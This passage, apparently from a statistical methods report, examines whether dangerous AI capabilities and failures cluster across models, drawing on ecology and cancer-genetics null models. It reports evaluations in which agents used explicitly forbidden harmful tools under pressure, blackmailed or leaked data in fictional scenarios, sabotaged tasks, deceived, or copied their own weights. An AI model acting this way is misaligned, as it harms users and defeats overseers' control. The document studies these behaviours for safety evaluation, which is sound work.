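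The risk is real because no single number fully describes a model. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the method behind Epoch AI's index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note that one model may lead at coding while another leads at tasks involving images. Wang and colleagues warn that the index they use, an average of two tests of academic knowledge (MMLU and GPQA), may miss a model's ability to act as an agent.

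### When capability is the reason for the cluster

Adjusting for general capability can remove the effect evaluators care about most. If general capability causes both A and B, models will acquire the two together as they improve, and the combination is no less dangerous for having a general cause. A test that compares only equally capable models cannot detect this pattern. Whether that matters depends on the question, so analysts need to decide what they are asking before they adjust.

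| Question | Analysis | Answer for the 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| If a model has A, how likely is it to have B? | Unadjusted comparison | 63%, compared with 8% for models without A |
| Does finding A reveal anything about B that the model's general capability doesn't? | Stratified test, partial correlation or regression | Perhaps: 71% compared with 33% among stronger models, p = 0.33 |
| How likely is a new, strong model to have both? | Rates within the stronger group | 50% |
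| Would training a model out of A also remove B? | An experiment on the model | The table can't say |

In the third question, general capability alone can make a large difference. Multiplying the overall base rates of 40% and 30% gives a 12% chance of having both behaviours. Multiplying the rates among stronger models, 70% and 60%, gives 42%, which is close to the observed 50% even without assuming any link within that group. The confounder should therefore matter a great deal to a safety team planning for the next generation of models. A team that has tested for A and measured general capability needs the adjusted result to decide whether a test for B is redundant.

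Adjusting for general capability can also hide a causal link between the behaviours themselves. If learning to plan long tasks made a model more capable in general, and this let it find software vulnerabilities, then planning would be a cause of finding vulnerabilities. Comparing models at the same level of general capability would hide this effect, because planning acts by raising general capability.

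### General factors in capability scores

How much these corrections matter depends on how far capabilities rise and fall together. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) summarises two early studies. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, and a general factor that correlated at about 0.6 with the number of model parameters.

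Most later studies use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance. For Ilić and Gignac's models, the first component captured 66%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). That paper's own analysis gave 90%, but with only 19 models and five benchmarks. Zhu found 79% for 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, on 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis instead and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

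The percentages are only loosely comparable. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that factor analysis gives each benchmark its own error term, whereas principal components absorb some of that error. The percentages also depend on the number of benchmarks. With five, the first principal component captures at least 20% of the variance even if the benchmarks are unrelated.

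The mix of models probably matters more. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks but warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures. A model from 2019 will lose to one from 2025 on almost any test. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Subtracting the trend over time cut that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5 to 33 percentage points. Zhu reports that when Kearns made a similar adjustment for model scale on a different leaderboard, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. A substantial general factor appears to remain after both corrections.

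Benchmark scores show some structure beyond general capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component captured only about half the variance in a broad collection of benchmarks. A second component, of borderline significance, separated models that were good at agentic tasks from models that were good at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models had the five highest scores on it. Zhu found only one factor by the usual criterion, which keeps a factor if it is larger than random data would produce. Yet three factors predicted a held-out benchmark slightly better than a single average did, explaining 81% of the variance instead of 77% on tests of economically useful work. This advantage is tentative because it held for linear prediction methods but reversed for methods based on decision trees.

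Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor, both relevant to the objection to adjusting. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Capability is a common cause only in the deep world, where dangerous capabilities should keep arriving together. If the contingent explanation is right, the link could break as soon as a developer trained for one skill and neglected another. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

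### Cyber, biology and autonomy

A brief literature search found no published test of whether cyber, biology and autonomy capabilities correlate more strongly than general capability predicts. Several organisations collect the kind of data such a test would need. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), for example, covers hacking, chemical, biological and nuclear tasks, and steps towards self-replication such as retrieving a model's weights and copying files between machines.

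AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts progress in all three areas. Success on hour-long software tasks, for instance, rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. But the step lines in its summary chart show the best result so far in each area, so they can never fall. They would rise together even if the best result in each area came from a different model, so they can't show whether the same models have all three capabilities.

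The test would be simple. An evaluator would adjust each model's cyber, biology and autonomy scores for an outside index and release date, then compute the three partial rank correlations, with a correction for testing three pairs. The obstacle is the small number of models. Wang and colleagues calculate that a test on about 19 models would have 80% power to detect only partial correlations of about 0.62 or more. By the same calculation, detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 would take about 86 models, even before any correction for multiple tests.

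### Whether safety scores follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far benchmarks presented as measures of safety measure general capability. They scored 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used the first principal component, which captured 71% of the variance, as each model's capability score. They then computed the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers in a conversation, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two answers. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other.

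Ren and colleagues report high correlations for many other safety benchmarks and argue that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. The two results above, however, concern which answers people or automated judges prefer. More capable models give better answers, so these correlations are unsurprising and provide little evidence about sabotage or deception.

Later work on harmful actions found much weaker links. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate what a model would do from what it can do. In each of their 5,874 scenarios, an agent had a task, a safe tool that always returned an error, and a harmful tool that was easy to use but explicitly forbidden. The researchers then sent the agent messages that increased the pressure, for example by shortening its deadline. On average, the 12 models used the harmful tool in 47%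 of scenarios, with a range from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These shares had a correlation of only about 0.10 with the models' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The paper describes this in one place as a correlation with harmful choices and in another as a correlation with safety, so its direction is unclear. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that capability is "largely decoupled" from the tendency to do harm. But with 12 models, a correlation of 0.10 has a 95% interval from about −0.50 to 0.64, which includes strong links in both directions. Ren and colleagues had also classed LMArena ratings as a safety benchmark, and the ratings' correlation of 0.62 with general capability makes them a weak measure for adjusting for capability.

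Models that misused tools in one PropensityBench domain often did so in others. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 66% of biosecurity scenarios and 86% of cybersecurity scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 4% and 16%. The overall score has a correlation of only about 0.1 with LMArena ratings. If the score in each domain is as weakly correlated with them, the ratings would account for a correlation of only 0.01 between domains (0.1 × 0.1), and adjusting for them would hardly change the link. Harmful choices could therefore cluster strongly for reasons unrelated to that measure of capability.

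*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) instead reports that the most capable models often had lower safety scores, although models' hazardous biology knowledge appeared unrelated to how often they refused harmful requests. Both observations come from scatter plots.

### Correlations that change with the panel

Wang and colleagues show that such patterns can easily depend on which models are in the sample. They ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models, and later measured capability and two more safety outcomes on a larger group. On all their scores, higher means safer.

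| Rank correlation between | Smaller panel | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising harmless agent records (R-Judge) and not completing harmful tasks (AgentHarm) | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18 models) |
| MMLU score and recognising harmless agent records | +0.85 (9 models) | +0.16 (20 models) |
| Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
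| Capability and resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety training | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

The first row looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety until the researchers added 11 models to the original seven. When they drew random sets of seven from all 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 18-model estimate is also unstable, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models are removed. The changes in the last two rows could be due to chance, as the 95% interval for each includes zero.

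The scoring rule also affects the correlation with capability. On R-Judge, where models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, MMLU scores correlated at 0.71 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of record, but at only 0.16 with accuracy on the safe ones. Depending on the metric, an evaluator could accurately report either that R-Judge performance tracks capability or that it doesn't.

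One link remained after adjustment: AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks had a partial correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. The 95% interval was 0.17 to 0.97 when the researchers resampled all of a developer's models together. Capability probably doesn't explain the link, because it was almost uncorrelated with jailbreak resistance in those models. But both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so they may be measuring the same behaviour.

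The developer appears to be a second confounder. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues still found differences between developers, with effect sizes of 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks. Each effect size is roughly the share of the remaining variation in ranks that lies between developers. If one developer trains its models against both failures and another against neither, the failures will cluster even among equally capable models.

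### Models that are harmless because they fail

Capability can also distort the scores. AgentHarm scores an agent as at least partly safe when it attempts a harmful task and fails. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in agents that operate smartphones in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*. They took 700 moments at which the next tap could cause harm, such as confirming an unauthorised payment, and recorded whether each of eight agents took the safe action, took the unsafe action or did nothing relevant. Their main analysis uses 684 of these moments.

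| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing relevant | Safe, when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |

AutoGLM 9B took unsafe actions almost as rarely as Claude Opus 4.6, but usually because it failed to do anything relevant. When Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots from 200 cases, the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, because the agents could no longer see what to press.

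Across the eight agents, performance on ordinary phone tasks correlated at 0.906 with taking any relevant action, but only at 0.239 with choosing safely once an agent acted. Tang and colleagues conclude that general ability does not reliably predict safe choices. With only eight agents, however, the 95% interval for the second correlation runs from about −0.56 to 0.81, which is too wide to show whether the two are related. A single agent can also change a correlation substantially. In the published rates, ordinary performance correlates with unsafe actions at about 0.01 across all eight agents, but at about −0.70 without AutoGLM 9B.

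Agents that can't act make unrelated failures look linked in an evaluation table. Suppose only ten of 20 agents can operate a phone. Half of these make unauthorised payments and half, independently, leak private data. Each failure then appears in five agents, and on average 2.5 agents show both. This is twice the average of 5 × 5/20 = 1.25 expected from shuffling each column across all 20 agents. Evaluators can avoid this by recording a 0 only when an agent was able to cause the harm and did not, and treating the result as missing when it was unable to.

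## Shuffling the table: which totals to hold fixed

Some models show more behaviours than others. An evaluator without an outside index of capability can still account for this by shuffling the marks in the evaluation table while keeping each model's row total (the number of behaviours it shows) fixed. Whether to do so depends on the hypothesis, because each of the three usual shuffles tests a different one.

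| What the shuffle keeps | Hypothesis under test |
|---|---|
| Only the number of ones | All behaviours are equally common, all models are equally prone to them, and no behaviours are linked |
| Column totals (column shuffle) | Base rates differ, but all models are equally prone to each behaviour, and no behaviours are linked |
| Row and column totals (fixed-totals shuffle) | Given how many behaviours each model shows and how common each behaviour is, every arrangement is equally likely |

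A small p-value is evidence against the whole null hypothesis, not just the part about links. If an analyst holds only the total number of ones fixed, the result may be significant just because some failures are more common than others. The fixed-totals shuffle allows for differences between behaviours and between models. It assumes that all remaining arrangements are equally likely, which has some justification because the Rasch model, the simplest item response model, implies it.

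The choice matters even in the invented table of six models, where sabotage and deception co-occur in three.

| What the shuffle keeps | Possible tables | Expected co-occurrence | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the number of ones | 2,704,156 | 1.43 | 0.11 |
| Column totals | 90,000 | 1.50 | 0.05 |
| Row and column totals | 24 | 1.83 | 0.083 |

At the 0.05 threshold, only the column shuffle supports a link between sabotage and deception. Keeping just the number of ones gives a larger p-value because sabotage and deception can then be more common in the shuffled tables than in the real one, which makes an overlap of three more likely. Under fixed totals, model A must keep all four failures and model F must keep none, so A always contributes one co-occurrence. The remaining failures can be arranged among the other four models in 24 ways, two of which give an overlap of three. Three is the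 largest possible overlap, so the smallest p-value this pair could have under fixed totals is 2/24, or about 0.083, which is above the threshold.

### The dispute over birds on islands

Ecologists have argued about which totals to fix since the 1970s. In 1975, Jared Diamond proposed "assembly rules" to explain which bird species live together on islands near New Guinea. Some pairs of species never shared an island, a pattern he called a checkerboard. The black myzomela lived on 23 of 41 surveyed islands and the black sunbird on 14, but never on the same one. Both birds are about the same size and feed with curved bills, and Diamond thought competition kept them apart. A column shuffle would put them together on about eight islands on average and keep them completely apart less than once in ten million shuffles.

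Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff objected in 1979 that nobody could interpret such patterns without knowing how many would arise if species did not compete. They compared real tables with random ones that had the same number of species on each island and the same number of islands for each species. They found that many of the real tables looked much like the random ones and concluded that the patterns were not evidence for assembly rules.

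Critics replied that the totals might reflect competition. If rivals had driven a bird from most islands, a shuffle that preserved its low total would build the effect of competition into the null model. The same objection applies to the row totals of AI models. Suppose that learning to deceive users also makes a model more likely to sabotage tasks and leak data. Deception would then raise the model's row total, and a shuffle that preserved the higher total would hide part of the effect.

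### Comparing error rates

Gotelli (2000), in *Null Model Analysis of Species Co-occurrence Patterns*, compared nine null models on artificial tables. One of his test statistics was the checkerboard score, which Lewi Stone and Alan Roberts introduced in 1990. For two behaviours with column totals cᵢ and cⱼ and an overlap of S, the number of checkerboard units is

(cᵢ − S)(cⱼ − S)

Each unit consists of one model that shows only the first behaviour and one that shows only the second. Sabotage and privacy leaks have column totals of 3 and 4, and two models show both, which gives (3 − 2)(4 − 2) = 2 units. Sabotage and deception always occur together, so they give none. The checkerboard score is the average number of units per pair of behaviours, so a high score means that behaviours tend not to occur in the same model.

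Gotelli measured false positives using random tables with no interactions between species, which he based on a survey of 17 finch species on 19 West Indian islands. The islands correspond to models and the species to behaviours. He counted a result as significant if it fell in the top or bottom 5% of shuffles, so a valid test should report a pattern in about 10% of the random tables. He also tested the real finch table, which had a checkerboard score of 3.79.

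| What the shuffle keeps | False positives with the checkerboard score | Expected score for the finches |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number of ones | 76% | 7.21 |
| Species per island (row totals) | 77% | 7.30 |
| Islands per species (column totals) | 8% | 2.93 |
| Both | 10% | 2.75 |

The finches appear to share islands far more than expected under the first two shuffles, but significantly less than expected under the other two. Real species differ widely in how many islands they occupy, but the first two shuffles make all the species about equally common. This raises the average product of their totals, and with it the expected score. An evaluator who ignored base rates could likewise mistakenly report clustering because some behaviours are rare.

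Gotelli measured power with an artificial table of 20 species and 20 sites in which 100 of the 190 species pairs never shared a site. He scrambled the table a little at a time, testing it after each change. With the checkerboard score, the fixed-totals test stayed significant until about half of the cell values had moved. He took this as evidence that a test can fix the totals and still detect real patterns. This only partly answers the critics, because every site in the artificial table had the same number of species, so the row totals could not have absorbed any of the effect.

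Gotelli also found that fixing the number of species per island made little difference, provided that the shuffle kept the base rates. This may not hold for AI models, which often differ greatly in how many failures they show, whereas the number of finch species per island varied no more than a column shuffle could plausibly produce. Gotelli recommended fixing the island totals for lists from islands that differ in size or quality, and using the column shuffle for standardised samples from similar places. By analogy, models from different developers resemble the differing islands, and repeated runs of one model on the same task resemble the standardised samples.

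### Tumours that differ in mutation rate

Cancer researchers have shown that a column shuffle can fail badly when the rows differ this much. They look for pairs of genes that tend to be altered in the same tumour, which might mean the alterations work together to drive the cancer. But some tumours have unstable genomes and accumulate alterations of all kinds, so any two genes will often be altered in the same tumours.

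In *A novel independence test for somatic alterations in cancer*, Canisius, Martens and Wessels (2016) simulated unrelated genes in tumours whose alteration rates varied realistically. A test that assumed equal rates across tumours found most pairs of genes significantly linked, even at strict thresholds. Fisher's exact test had the same problem.

Their alternative, called DISCOVER, gives every tumour its own probability of having each gene altered. It chooses the probabilities so that the expected totals for each tumour and each gene match the observed ones. If pₘᵢ is the probability that tumour m has gene i altered, the expected overlap between genes i and j is

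Σ pₘᵢ × pₘⱼ

where the sum runs over all tumours. In an illustration with five tumours, two genes are each altered in two of them. Equal rates predict an overlap of 5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.8 tumours, but allowing for each tumour's rate raises this to 1.5. DISCOVER thus matches both sets of totals on average, while a fixed-totals shuffle matches them exactly.

Canisius and colleagues then tested 404 alterations in 3,386 tumours from 12 cancer types. The equal-rates test found 21,627 significant co-occurrences, almost a third of the pairs tested. DISCOVER found none at a false discovery rate of 1%, and one at 3%. AI evaluators should expect a similar problem. The models in PropensityBench, for example, differed widely in how often they chose the harmful tool, and a column shuffle would treat them as interchangeable.

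Fisher's test, the older method, is still used. *Quantitative functional profiling of ERCC2 mutations deciphers cisplatin sensitivity in bladder cancer* reports it alongside DISCOVER, but notes that it overstates the evidence for co-occurrence. Other cancer researchers shuffle the table with fixed totals. *A systematic analysis of genetic interactions and their underlying biology*, a study of childhood cancers, used a million shuffled tables for its permutation test.

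The large number of shuffles matters when there are many pairs to test. The usual formula for the p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled tables that reach the observed overlap) / (1 + the number of shuffled tables). It counts the observed table as one of the arrangements, so the p-value can never be zero. With 10,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001, which is too large to pass a Bonferroni correction for all the pairs in Petrova and Burden's suite.

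### Five tables and the swap algorithm

Shuffling each column separately changes the row totals, so a fixed-totals shuffle needs a different procedure. For example, suppose three models, X, Y and Z, have row totals of 2, 1 and 1, and three behaviours have column totals of 2, 1 and 1. Only five tables have these totals, and the shuffle must produce one of them.

| Table | X shows | Y shows | Z shows | Co-occurring pair | Tables one swap away |
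|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 and 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| II | 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| III | 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| IV | 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| V | 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 and 3 | 4 |

Behaviours 1 and 2 co-occur in two of the five tables, so their expected overlap is 0.4. Under a column shuffle it would be 2 × 1/3 = 0.67. This is higher because a column shuffle sometimes gives one model all three behaviours, whereas no model here shows more than two. Fixing the row totals can therefore lower the expected overlap as well as raise it.

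Listing every table is impractical for a real suite. The swap algorithm instead makes a long series of small random changes:

1. Start with the observed table.
2. Pick two models and two behaviours at random.
3. If one model shows only the first behaviour and the other shows only the second, exchange the two behaviours between the models.
4. Otherwise, leave the table unchanged but count the attempt as a step.
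5. Repeat many times, saving a copy of the table at regular intervals.

Each exchange preserves all the totals, because the two models each gain one behaviour and lose another, and each behaviour is still found in the same number of models. Repeated exchanges can reach every table with the same totals.

Step 4 counts failed attempts as steps so that the algorithm doesn't favour some tables over others. In the small example, there are nine ways to choose two models and two behaviours. Four of them produce an exchange from table V, but only three do from any other table. If the analyst ignores failed attempts, the algorithm spends 4/16, or 25%, of its steps at V in the long run and 18.75% at each of the other four tables, because more routes lead to V. Counting failed attempts keeps the algorithm longer at the tables with fewer exits. Every possible move between two tables then has the same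 probability, 1/9, as the move back, so each table receives its correct share of 20%.

Ignoring failed attempts would raise the estimated overlap between behaviours 2 and 3 from 0.20 to 0.25. The bias is probably smaller in larger tables. Gotelli saved a new table after every successful exchange, without counting failures, and his false-positive rate was still about right. But counting failures takes no extra effort. The *permat* functions in vegan, a free ecology package for R, include a method that does this, called "tswap" (short for trial swap).

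### Faster shuffles with Curveball

The swap algorithm wastes much of its effort. In a well-known table of Darwin's finches, only about 3% of the 10,608 possible choices of two rows and two columns allow an exchange, according to *A Fast MCMC for the Uniform Sampling of Binary Matrices* (2019). Strona, Nappo and colleagues (2014), in *The Babe Ruth Algorithm*, proposed a faster method, now known as Curveball, which they compared to children trading baseball cards:

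1. Pick two models at random.
2. Set aside the behaviours that both models show.
3. Pool the behaviours that only one of them shows.
4. Deal the pool back at random, giving each model as many behaviours as it contributed.
5. Count the trade as a step, even if both models get back what they had.

In the invented table, model B shows sabotage, deception and privacy leaks, and model E shows privacy leaks and reward hacking. Both show privacy leaks, so those are set aside, which leaves three behaviours in the pool. B must receive two of them and E one. There are three ways to do this, including the one that restores the original table.

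*fastball* (2021), which presents an even faster version of Curveball, points out that one trade can shuffle a table as much as many swaps. On a random 100-by-100 table, Strona and colleagues needed about 50,000 swaps to scramble the table as thoroughly as possible, but fewer than 200 trades. Each trade takes longer than a swap, so Curveball was only about twenty times faster in computing time. *Non-Uniform Sampling of Fixed Margin Binary Matrices* (2020) cites a proof by Carstens that Curveball can sample every table with equal probability, so the faster method need not bias the sample.

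### Checking that the shuffle has run long enough

Both algorithms start from the observed table, so the first few shuffled tables will resemble it. If the analyst saves them too early, the observed overlap will look more ordinary than it is. *Comparing the Switch and Curveball Markov Chains for Sampling Binary Matrices* (2017) defines the mixing time as the number of steps it takes for the result to be almost a random draw from all the tables with the right totals.

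Nobody can observe mixing directly, but if a statistic is still drifting, the algorithm has not mixed. Strona and colleagues increased the number of trades until the average number of checkerboard units stopped changing. Across 295 real ecological tables, this took between 3 and 366 trades, with an average of about 24. An evaluator should also track the overlap being tested, since one statistic can settle before another.

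*Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026) describes a more thorough check. The researchers ran Curveball four times with different random seeds. Each run discarded the first 50 sweeps, then saved 10,000 tables, ten sweeps apart. A sweep is as many attempted trades as there are rows available for trading. About 63% of trades changed the table, so the algorithm was not stuck. The researchers also plotted the statistics over time and measured how strongly each saved table resembled earlier ones. However, all four runs started from the observed table, so their agreement is weaker evidence of mixing than agreement between runs with different starting points.

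The shuffle must not place a 1 where a result is missing, for example because an agent was unable to cause a particular harm. This restriction can prevent the swap algorithm from reaching some valid tables. Suppose that three models each show a different one of three behaviours, and each model has a missing result for a different behaviour. Two arrangements are possible, but no single swap turns one into the other, so the algorithm would never leave the observed table. The proof in *Non-Uniform Sampling of Fixed Margin Binary Matrices* covers missing cells only when they follow a monotonic pattern, such as when each weaker model lacks every result that a stronger one lacks. For other patterns, the analyst should confirm that the algorithm can reach all the valid tables.

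### The total number of co-occurring pairs never changes

A fixed-totals shuffle can't test whether co-occurrence is high overall. A model that shows r behaviours contributes r(r − 1)/2 co-occurring pairs, whichever behaviours they are. If Sᵢⱼ is the overlap between behaviours i and j, and rₘ is the row total of model m, then counting the pairs by behaviour or by model must give the same answer:

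Σ Sᵢⱼ = Σ rₘ(rₘ − 1)/2

The left-hand sum runs over all pairs of behaviours and the right-hand sum over all models. The right-hand side depends only on the row totals, so a shuffle that keeps those totals fixed can't change it. In the invented table it equals 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 11. If one pair of behaviours overlaps less after a trade, the other pairs combined must overlap more by the same amount. So the test can show that some pairs are more strongly linked than others, but it can't show that behaviours in general tend to occur together.

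The limitation is most severe with only two behaviours. In the earlier example, five of the 20 models had both capability A and capability B. Only those five have a row total of 2, so every fixed-totals shuffle gives an overlap of five. The p-value is therefore 1, compared with 0.018 under a column shuffle. The fixed-totals test needs at least three behaviours to work at all, and works better with many more because each pair then has less influence on the row totals.

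An analyst can test overall co-occurrence by comparing the total number of pairs in the table with the totals from column shuffles. Column shuffles of the invented table produce 8.83 pairs on average, and about 15% produce 11 or more. Ecologists usually run the same test with the variance ratio, which is the variance of the row totals divided by the sum of the column variances. The ratio is above 1 when behaviours co-occur more than independence predicts, and it is 1.76 here. Gotelli notes that the row and column totals determine the variance ratio, so it cannot vary under a fixed-totals shuffle. The average correlation across 13 OpenAI models is also a measure of overall co-occurrence, so a column shuffle was the right kind of shuffle for testing it.

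The same arithmetic affects how to read the cancer results. If the tumour rates in DISCOVER come only from the genes under test, the total observed overlap cannot exceed the total expected overlap, so a finding that co-occurrence is not widespread would be unsurprising. Canisius and colleagues estimated the rates from all genes, including rarely altered ones, which loosens this constraint but may not remove it. Their result is strong evidence that differences between tumours can explain most of the apparent links. It doesn't show that altered genes rarely occur together, or that the differences between tumours are unrelated to those genes.

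### Clustering and avoidance in the same table

Because the total is constant, a table in which some pairs of behaviours rarely occur together will also tend to contain pairs that often do. Suppose four models each show two of four behaviours, and each behaviour appears in two models. In 18 of the 90 possible tables, the behaviours form two pairs, and those in each pair always occur together and never with the other pair. These tables have a checkerboard score of 2.67, compared with 2 for the other 72. An ecologist might take the higher score as a sign of competition, even though an evaluator would describe the same tables as two perfect clusters.

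Ulrich and Gotelli (2013), in *Pattern detection in null model analysis*, found the same ambiguity in real data. They applied the fixed-totals shuffle to 471 published tables, using one statistic meant to detect avoidance and another meant to detect clustering. Both statistics were significantly high in 65 tables. Ulrich and Gotelli recommend breaking a whole-table result down into individual pairs. An evaluator who wants to know whether sabotage and deception occur together should therefore test their overlap directly, correcting for the number of pairs, instead of relying on a checkerboard score for the suite.

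### Nested tables

The fixed-totals shuffle has no power at all when a table is perfectly nested, meaning that every behaviour shown by a model with a lower row total is also shown by every model with a higher one. Dangerous capabilities could easily form this pattern if some are harder than others:

| Model | Scan a network | Break into it | Copy itself to another machine | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
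| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An exchange requires two models that each show a behaviour the other lacks. In a nested table, the stronger model of any pair shows every behaviour the weaker one shows, so no exchange is possible. Since exchanges can reach every table with the same totals, the observed table must be the only one, and every test statistic has a p-value of 1.

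Adding models does not help if the table remains nested. Suppose 20 models are tested for the three capabilities above, and 12 can scan a network, eight of those 12 can also break in, and six of those eight can also copy themselves. A column shuffle gives a p-value of 0.0007 for the overlap between breaking in and self-copying. The fixed-totals shuffle gives a p-value of 1, even though every model that can copy itself can also break in.

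Tables that are only nearly nested have a few other arrangements with the same totals, but often too few for a useful test. Ulrich and Gotelli generated artificial tables that were highly nested because both species and sites differed greatly, and found that the fixed-totals shuffle could not detect the pattern. An analyst should therefore report how many arrangements are possible, or at least the smallest p-value the shuffle could produce, before treating a non-significant result as evidence against clustering. A perfectly nested table could come from a single underlying ability or from a chain in which each skill depends on the one before it, and the fixed-totals shuffle can't distinguish the two.

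### Which behaviours to count in the row totals

How well a row total measures a model's general tendency depends on which tests are in the suite. If eight of ten tests involve hacking, fixing the row totals mostly controls for hacking skill. Canisius and colleagues compared DISCOVER with an older method that preserves each tumour's total across frequently altered genes only. The older method was less sensitive, and they suggest the narrower set of genes may be one reason.

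Fixing the row totals causes a further problem when a suite mixes capabilities with failures. One model may have five dangerous capabilities and no failures, while another has no dangerous capabilities and five failures. Their row totals are equal, so the shuffle treats them as equally likely to show any given capability or failure. *Cancer type-dependent genetic interactions between cancer driver alterations indicate plasticity of epistasis* covers a similar mixture, tumours with three kinds of genetic alteration, and preserves the totals for each kind separately. It also shuffles each type of cancer separately, as an evaluator could do with model families.

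An evaluator can likewise fix each model's number of capabilities and number of failures separately, by shuffling the two sets of columns independently. This avoids treating a capable, well-behaved model as equivalent to a weak, badly behaved one. But it fixes the total number of capability-failure pairs, because each model contributes its number of capabilities multiplied by its number of failures. An evaluator could use this shuffle to find that hacking skill goes with sabotage more than with privacy leaks, but would need a different test for whether capable models fail more often in general, such as the correlation between models' capability and failure totals.

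## Item response models as the null

The fixed-totals shuffle assumes that all tables with the same totals are equally likely. Item response models describe the conditions under which that is true and offer alternatives for when it isn't. Psychologists developed them for exams, with students as rows and questions as columns. Standard versions give each row a single hidden level and assume that, among rows at the same level, results in different columns are independent. Clustering then means any association between columns that the hidden level can't explain.

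### Levels, difficulties, slopes and floors

Write σ(z) for 1/(1 + exp(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. If θₘ is the level of AI model m, the three standard versions are:

| Version | Chance that AI model m shows behaviour i | Properties of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | σ(θₘ − bᵢ) | Difficulty bᵢ |
| Two-parameter | σ(aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ)) | Difficulty bᵢ and slope aᵢ |
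| Three-parameter | gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ) × σ(aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ)) | Difficulty bᵢ, slope aᵢ and floor gᵢ |

In an exam, the level is a student's ability and b is the difficulty of a question. The same interpretation works for dangerous capabilities. For failures, the level is an AI model's general proneness to fail, and a "difficult" behaviour is a rare one that only the most failure-prone models are likely to show.

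The slope measures how closely a behaviour follows the level. It might be steep for hacking, if success depends almost entirely on general skill, and shallow for privacy leaks, if they depend mostly on how each developer handled that one problem. It can also be negative, as with a clumsy failure that stronger models avoid. The Rasch model gives every behaviour the same positive slope, so it allows neither differing slopes nor negative ones.

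The floor is the chance of a 1 at the lowest levels of the latent trait. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that picks at random has a 25% chance of being right. When a 1 records a failure, the floor might come from grader errors. If a grader flags 5% of harmless transcripts as sabotage, even a model that never sabotages has a 5% chance of a 1.

| Level (difficulty 0) | Slope 1, no floor | Slope 2, no floor | Slope 1, floor of 25% |
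|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 12% | 45% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| +1 | 73% | 88% | 80% |

### The fixed-totals shuffle as an exact test

Under the Rasch model, the probability of a whole table is the product of one term per cell:

P(table) = Π exp(xₘᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ)) / (1 + exp(θₘ − bᵢ))

Here xₘᵢ is 1 if AI model m shows behaviour i and 0 otherwise. The denominators are the same for every table. Multiplying the numerators adds up their exponents, which gives

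exp(Σ rₘθₘ − Σ cᵢbᵢ)

where rₘ is a row total and cᵢ a column total. The individual ones and zeros matter only through these totals, so two tables with the same totals have the same probability, whatever the levels and difficulties. As Nie, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Snake Algorithm*, point out, an analyst can therefore test the Rasch model by sampling these tables uniformly. There is no need to estimate a single level or difficulty. The fixed-totals p-value of 0.083 for sabotage and deception in the invented table is exact under any Rasch model.

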